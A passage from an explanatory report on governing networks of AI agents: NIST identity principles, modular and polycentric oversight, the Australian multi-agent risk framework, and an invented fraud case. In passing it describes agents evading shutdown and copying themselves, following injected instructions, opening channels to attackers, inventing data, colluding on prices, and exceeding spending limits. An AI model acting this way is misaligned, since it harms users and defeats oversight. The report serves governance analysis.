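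In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October and lists ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an identity separate from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and it should leave a record it cannot alter. The principles drew on more than 600 responses to the concept paper.

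NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations and a practical guide, but in November its cybersecurity centre, NCCoE, was still inviting comments on the project's scope on the project website, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (US agencies now have to use "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".) David Soto, the security chief of Trellix, described the government's efforts to IT Brew as "barely starting". His description seems harsh about the principles themselves, but fair about their use, since no company has to follow them.

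The principles also cover only part of the problem. According to Biometric Update, they address impersonation, stolen credentials, agents that accumulate too much access, and hidden instructions that trick an agent into expanding its reach. Even if every agent were properly identified and had valid credentials, sellers' agents could still match one another's prices, and agents could jam a shared system by polling it too often.

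### Do any binding rules apply?

As of late 2026, there seems to be no binding rule written specifically for interactions between agents that serve different principals. De Rivoire notes that the United States has no federal AI law and that 82 of the state acts concern chatbots. He thinks the EU's AI Act applies to agents in high-risk uses. However, the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the duties for those uses have moved to December 2027 and August 2028.

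General laws still bind the people and companies behind the agents. For example, US consumers can dispute fraudulent credit card charges, and the price limits on US stock exchanges apply whether a person or an agent places the order. Competition law forbids companies from fixing prices through their agents, but a violation generally requires some form of agreement, so the law may not cover agents that only watch and match one another's prices.

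These laws are hard to apply to an agent that nobody can trace. Chan and colleagues note that linking agents to legal entities could provide evidence that an agent made a contract on someone's behalf. A trusted intermediary could keep the entity's name private and reveal it only to authorised parties, for example for a lawsuit. Adapting existing rules to agents, which Soto prefers to starting again, also requires knowing whose agent did what.

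### Which protections can wait?

A protection is hard to add later if many parties must support it, if it depends on information that nobody can recover afterwards, or if it must be in place before an emergency. The table sorts protections by these tests. The sorting is a judgement, because no study has measured how hard each protection is to add to an existing agent network.

| Protection | When to add it | Main reason |
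|---|---|---|
| Identity | Early | Every partner must recognise it, and habits such as password sharing are hard to break |
| Attribution | Early, at least in basic form | Laws and penalties need someone to hold responsible |
| Records | Early | Nobody can recreate a record that was never kept |
| A means to stop agents | Early | It must work before an attack begins |
| Tools for binding commitments | Can wait | They need agents that can handle complex agreements |
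| Reputation scores | Can wait | Operators can recalculate them from old records |
| Numerical limits on contacts | Can wait | An operator can change a number within hours |
| A common standard for reversing actions | Can wait | A single company can reverse its own transactions without one |

The case for building in governance early is clearest for identity, but only for a basic version of it. Each agent needs a unique identifier that others can verify, with room to add new kinds of proof. Designers can decide later whether every agent must reveal its owner and which documents count as proof.

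Attribution may be easier to add later than it seems. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent to its owner without registering every agent in advance. An investigator exposes the agent to distinctive content, called a canary, and the company that provides the agent searches for the session where the canary appeared. In tests on real agents, detection of canaries made of particular words was near-perfect when nobody tried to evade it. For hostile owners, the paper uses canaries based on meaning, which survive paraphrasing. Filtering them out also makes the agent worse at its task.

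This weakens the argument that every agent must register from the start. But the method works only if the provider can search its sessions and is willing to cooperate, and an agent that runs on its owner's computer has no provider. The method therefore makes early records more important, because they let operators add other protections later. Recording only the sender, recipient and task of each request would expose less private information than keeping full messages.

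Operators need to be able to stop individual agents as well as act quickly. If 40 agents share one key, their operator can't cut off a single compromised agent without stopping the other 39. Separate credentials solve this, and short-lived ones also let the operator cut off agents it can no longer reach. If a credential expires after an hour and the operator refuses to renew it, the agent loses access within the hour. With a key that lasts a year, the agent could continue for months unless someone notices and cancels the key. Operators also need to test the emergency procedure regularly, since a faulty one could shut down healthy agents.

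Some protections may be useful before there is a common standard for them. Chan and colleagues note that oversight tools and ways to undo an agent's actions help even if few others adopt them. PocketOS, for example, could have required confirmation for deletions without any other company changing its software.

Experience with agents could also help in designing a common standard for reversing their actions. Online shops may resist such a standard because they could no longer predict how many orders would be reversed. Easy reversals could also make developers and users less careful, since someone else would pay for their mistakes. To counter this, Chan and colleagues suggest insurance terms such as making users pay part of each loss. To set that share, insurers need data on how often agents make mistakes and how much those mistakes cost, which they can collect only after agents have been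 trading for some time.

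## Can governance be divided into modules?

Even if a network needs some protections from the start, a single authority does not have to provide them all. Under modular governance, separate overseers set the rules for different parts or functions of a network. They connect their work through interfaces, which are things they have agreed to exchange or recognise, such as a format for orders or a proof of identity.

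Overseers can divide the governance of an agent network by system, by function or by level of authority, and each division leaves a different gap. If a clothing marketplace and a hospital each govern only the agents on their own systems, both may miss an agent that carries a patient's details from one to the other. If separate bodies handle identity, payments, monitoring and disputes, each can become expert in its own job, but there may be no body that sees a whole transaction. If a company sets spending limits, an industry body sets message formats and a government defines fraud, each may expect another to deal with a new problem.

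Most real arrangements mix these divisions. In the shoe purchase, the shop governs its own site, the payment firm performs one function for many shops, and consumer law applies to both.

### Why modules can work

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, explained in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) why so many complex systems consist of smaller ones. He imagined two watchmakers who make watches with 1,000 parts. One adds the parts in a single sequence, and his unfinished watch falls apart whenever a customer interrupts him. The other builds stable groups of ten parts, so when he is interrupted he loses only the group he is working on. If the chance of interruption is 1% each time they add a part, the second watchmaker finishes 90% of his groups at the first attempt, while the first finishes about one watch in 23,000 attempts.

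Rules can benefit in the same way. A payment service that finds a flaw in its fraud checks can replace them without asking every marketplace to rewrite its terms, as long as the service still accepts the same kind of order.

Governance can be divided into modules if the system is what Simon called nearly decomposable, meaning that the parts of a module affect one another strongly but the modules affect one another only weakly. Each module then behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it responds only to the overall behaviour of the others. If failures spread between modules with a reproduction number of 0.2, meaning that each failed module causes an average of 0.2 others to fail, one initial failure leads to an average of 1.25 failed modules, including the first. At 0.9, the average is ten. Separate overseers can mostly deal with failures in their own modules when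 the number is as low as 0.2.

Agents can break this condition by reacting to one another very quickly. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening in 2027 when competing reservation agents make phantom bookings to secure seats for their users. The restaurants' agents respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices to match the apparent demand. Hundreds of people end up without a meal while tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants. Each system meets its own objective, so an overseer who checked only those objectives would find nothing wrong.

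### Ostrom's conditions for many centres

Simon's argument is about how strongly modules affect one another, while the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied who should govern them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she examined communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems, some for centuries, without state control or private ownership.

She identified eight design principles behind the lasting arrangements. They had clear boundaries and rules that fitted local conditions, and most users could help change those rules. Monitors answered to the users, penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, and people could settle disputes cheaply. Governments respected the users' right to organise. In larger systems, local groups were also nested inside wider ones, in several layers.

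Ostrom's work is a major source for the idea of polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate in the same domain. Members of the communities she studied expected to stay for a long time and could usually see who was taking too much. Agent networks often lack these advantages. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that agents' identities are transient and that dismissal does not deter them. The members of an agent commons would therefore have to be the agents' principals, who can lose money or access.

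Members can also discipline an authority by leaving it, but this threat weakens as the group grows. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, model agents that share a fixed cost κ per round by joining a centre that makes decisions for them. In a group of *m* members, including the centre, each pays κ/*m*. The centre can exploit a member and gain *d* per round for *L* rounds, after which members may leave. The victim then leaves with probability α, and the game continues after each round with probability δ. A departure raises the centre's own share of the cost from κ/*m* to κ/(*m* − 1), so the centre has no reason to exploit anyone if

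*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ ακδ^*L* / [*d*(1 − δ^*L*)].

Suppose that the cost is 12, the centre gains 1 per round from exploitation, half of all victims leave, and the game continues with a probability of 90%. If members can leave after every round, a centre can have at most seven members, so thirty agents would need at least five centres. A centre loses 0.29 per round when one of seven members leaves, compared with 6 when one of two leaves. If members can leave only every five rounds, the limit falls to three members per centre and the agents need ten centres.

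The limit assumes that the centre cannot replace a member that leaves. Audits, reputation or legal penalties could keep a larger centre honest. A marketplace with a million agents would probably need them, because losing one agent would do it little harm.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also ran ten simulations with 30 language-model agents each. Several centres repeatedly emerged, both when independent agents formed groups and when concentrated authority broke up. But the groups did not last, because agents moved to larger groups to share the fees, centres exploited them, and members left to form new groups. A network with several centres can therefore still come to be dominated by one. GPT-6 Sol was about as willing to lead as the smaller GPT-6 Luna, but it started exploiting members more often in the same situations.

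### Experiments with different rules

Other experiments suggest that the best structure depends on the task. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) turned seven historical political institutions into rules for groups of agents and tested them with three commercial models on two benchmarks. With the same model, the gap between the best and worst institutions could exceed 57 percentage points. The rankings changed with the model, the benchmark and the type of task. This is a reason to let different parts of a network choose their own structure, but the study measured how well groups performed their tasks, not how much harm they did to others.

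*LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) tests a single central layer of rules. A language model proposed ways to persuade 80 simulated agents to cooperate, and the researchers made 70% of the proposals break the rules, for example by using fear or exaggeration. The table compares three regimes. The overall score multiplies cooperation by measures of autonomy, integrity and fairness.

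| Regime | Cooperation | Autonomy | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0.873 | 0.867 | 0.645 |
| Ban on forbidden messages | 0.802 | 0.960 | 0.733 |
| Ban, plus a preference for gentler messages and limits on their effect | 0.770 | 0.985 | 0.741 |

The simple ban produced about 92% of the improvement in the overall score. The remaining difference, 0.008, is much smaller than the normal variation within each regime. The autonomy gain is also partly built into the model, because the agents' equations lower autonomy as exposure to persuasion rises, and the full set of rules reduces exposure by design. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that central rules protect real agents. It does show that a rule can look harmful or helpful depending on whether one measures cooperation alone.

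### The Australian framework

Reid and colleagues sort agent networks into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a common framework, which they may negotiate themselves or receive from a platform. In open environments, no central authority governs the agents.

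The singular tier includes a hypothetical travel assistant. An employee asks a chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. In a second, real case, from the AI Village in 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and another agent created an empty file with the list's name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

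A form with required fields would have prevented the wrong booking, but it is not enough between two companies. In one federated example, a buyer's agent orders 18 bags of coffee for 7 March. The supplier's agent reads the same data as 18 crates for 3 July, because the companies never agreed on units or date formats. In another example, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then cuts the limit to $10,000 during negotiations. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

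In open environments, the victims may have no relationship with the party that failed. A compromised public tool, if popular, can pass harmful instructions to agents at dozens of companies. Reid and colleagues also consider agents that copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. This is a possible future failure, unlike the list in the AI Village.

| Tier | Failure | Main controls | Who can apply them |
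|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Wrong flight | A form with required fields | The company |
| Singular | Invented list | Labels showing where each file came from | The operator |
| Federated | Misread coffee order | Agreed meanings and an enforced message format | The participants and their platform |
| Federated | Purchase above the limit | A new check before closing, then a cooling-off period | The buyer for the check, the marketplace for the cooling-off period |
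| Open | Compromised tool | Distrust of tool output, signed releases and withdrawal of bad tools | Each company for its own agents, publishers and registries for the rest |
| Open | Self-copying agents | Caps on spending and computing power, and shutdown across platforms | Each company for the caps, nobody for the shutdown |

A company can enter a different tier without noticing. A customer-service agent built to talk to people may start dealing with customers' agents, which the company does not govern. An agent can also leave a governed marketplace if another party persuades it to continue the conversation elsewhere, where even sound marketplace rules no longer apply. The security company Zenity Labs demonstrated a related attack, in which a compromised agent opened a new chat channel to the attacker.

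The framework is more useful for finding who can act than for choosing a control, because it lists options without prescribing any or comparing their effectiveness. The two higher tiers are also based on less experience, because in mid-2026 companies rarely connected agents across business functions deliberately. Walmart, for example, already uses agents to negotiate with suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers.

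### Two ways to enter the open internet

Reid and colleagues describe two opposite designs for companies that let their agents deal with strangers. In one, the company limits what its agent can do, for example by allowing it only to answer questions from a product catalogue. The company then needs little trust in the other party, but the agent loses much of its usefulness.

Alternatively, it can use a general-purpose agent that relies on voluntary standards. Such an agent needs trusted services, which may include an identity registry, a reputation system and a directory of tools. It also needs a way to find other agents that use the same standards and to check that they do.

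Agents can influence the services that are supposed to protect them. According to research that Reid and colleagues cite, the share of MCP server tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Such tools are not necessarily harmful, but a public directory may have nobody to review them. Reputation can also be unreliable, because praise from many agents could come from one person. On Moltbook, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of at least 88 each.

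Existing organisations leave several gaps. Standards for digital credentials are mature, but no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents across the open internet, and there is no reliable way to tell everyone when a credential is no longer valid. No single operator can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted honest trade. Nobody is in a position to monitor how all the agents interact.

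Companies also tend to keep failures private, so public databases mostly record harm that has already become news. Some harm results from many reasonable actions, with no one actor mainly responsible. These gaps are a reason to doubt that polycentric governance will emerge on its own once it is useful. Someone has to bring the parties together and pay for the shared services, and every company would prefer to leave that to others.

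### Separate economies for agents

If common rules are hard to agree on, one alternative is to keep agents' markets partly separate from the rest of the economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call such a set of markets a "sandbox economy". They describe it by whether people designed it or it arose by accident, and by how permeable it is, meaning how much events inside and outside affect each other. By default, they expect it to be accidental and highly permeable, which would mean that agents take part in the existing economy.

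One way to reduce permeability is to give agents their own currency. Suppose two people's assistants are trying to book the same hotel room. One lets the other have it in exchange for agent currency, which it later spends on a request its user cares about more. Agents could make thousands of such trades without moving any dollars. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people might oversee exchanges between the agent currency and ordinary money.

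Limiting how much of a separate currency each participant may hold can cap losses, though it does not prevent them. If each of 10,000 firms may put no more than $1,000 into an agent market, a complete collapse destroys at most $10 million of their deposits. The cap would not cover other effects, such as a bakery having no bread to sell because its agent failed to order flour. A separate currency also does little about differences in capability between agents, since more capable assistants tend to negotiate better deals for their users.

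Complete separation would make the economy useless, because agents need to obtain real goods and services for people. The right degree of separation may depend on the sector. Tomašev and colleagues think regulators might require agents to pass tests in a sealed environment before high-risk uses, but not before low-risk ones.

They also stress that no single party controls permeability. If one exchange limits conversions and another doesn't, agents can use the second. Keeping one part of the economy separate therefore requires a rule that everyone at its boundary follows. The proposal is a framework and includes no experiments showing how much separation would contain a crash.

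### A false order that passes every check

The following invented case shows how overseers can each miss a failure. The woman in the shoe purchase tells her agent to buy one pair for less than $100. Four shops on a marketplace secretly belong to the same fraudster. The first accepts her agent's order for $95, then tells the agent that it has cancelled the order. The same thing happens when the agent tries the other three shops. She pays $380 and never receives any shoes.

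| Overseer | Its rules | What its records show |
|---|---|---|
| The firm that runs her agent | No order above $100, and only one open order at a time | Four orders of $95, each placed after the shop cancelled the previous one |
| Marketplace | Registered sellers, existing listings and a price the buyer accepts | Four ordinary orders at four registered shops |
| Payment service | A valid credential and no payment above $100 | Four valid payments |

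Every overseer followed its own rules. The failure arose because her agent took "cancelled" to mean that she would get her money back. The payment service never received a refund request, so its records still show four completed sales. As with the coffee order, two systems accepted the same event but interpreted it differently.

A shared identifier for her instruction would have prevented this at the second shop. Each payment would refer to the same signed mandate, which allows one pair for at most $100 in total. The payment service would reject the second payment because the first $95 was still spent. The service would have to check the current mandate rather than a copy from the start of the search, or it could repeat the mistake in the server purchase.

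Other forms of identity would help less. Verifying who owned the shops might have shown the marketplace that all four belonged to one person, but the fraudster could have registered them through four people. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop, its bank and the card issuer recognise that an agent made a purchase. This is useful in a dispute, but it would not have exposed the false cancellations.

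Incident reports would have come too late for the first victim but could protect others. Suppose the shops deceive ten agents per minute and the first complaint arrives after 15 minutes. If the report reaches the payment service five minutes later, about 200 buyers will already have lost money. If the three companies exchange reports only once a day, the shops could deceive 1,000 agents in under two hours, before anyone outside the marketplace knows. The reports need not reveal everything about customers. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

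What anyone can do about the report depends on their authority to halt payments. If payments clear after an hour, the payment service can still cancel those of all 200 buyers, worth up to $76,000, but if they clear at once, it can only stop new ones. When shops can switch to another payment service, both services have to halt payments, just as one stock exchange cannot end a sell-off by pausing trading alone. Because rivals could file false reports, a halt should expire quickly unless someone finds evidence to extend it.

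### When is a common layer necessary?

Governing each module separately is enough when a failure stays within one module and that module's overseer can detect it and stop or reverse it in time. For example, a company can choose how its coding agents name their files, and a marketplace can set its return policy. If either choice turns out badly, the people responsible can change it without waiting for anyone else.

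Overseers need a minimum common layer when each holds only part of the evidence or controls only part of the response. For trade between companies, this layer should include mandates and identities that every party can check, a common format for urgent incident reports, and agreed authority to halt a transaction. It also needs shared definitions of the few terms these depend on, such as "cancelled" and "refunded". Companies can still use their own reputation scores, fraud models and spending limits, in line with Ostrom's idea of local rules within wider ones.

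A common layer could have several identity issuers that use the same format and recognise one another's credentials, because a single issuer would become another vulnerable hub. All of them would need to meet minimum standards, since an attacker would go to the least careful issuer.

The group that writes a shared interface may affect what it protects. *Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) analysed 4,323 records of participation in two protocols that address the same technical problem. The community behind ERC-8004, an identity standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, concentrated on security mechanisms and principles, while participants in a corporate-governed protocol spread their attention across engineering tasks. Two protocols are too few to attribute the difference to governance alone, but the comparison suggests that an interface needs both kinds of discussion.

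This minimum is not enough for some failures. If sellers' agents match one another's prices, only an overseer that can compare prices across sellers, such as the marketplace or a competition authority, would notice. If the sellers operate on several marketplaces, the marketplaces would have to combine their data to detect the matching. They may have little incentive to do so if they earn a percentage of every sale.
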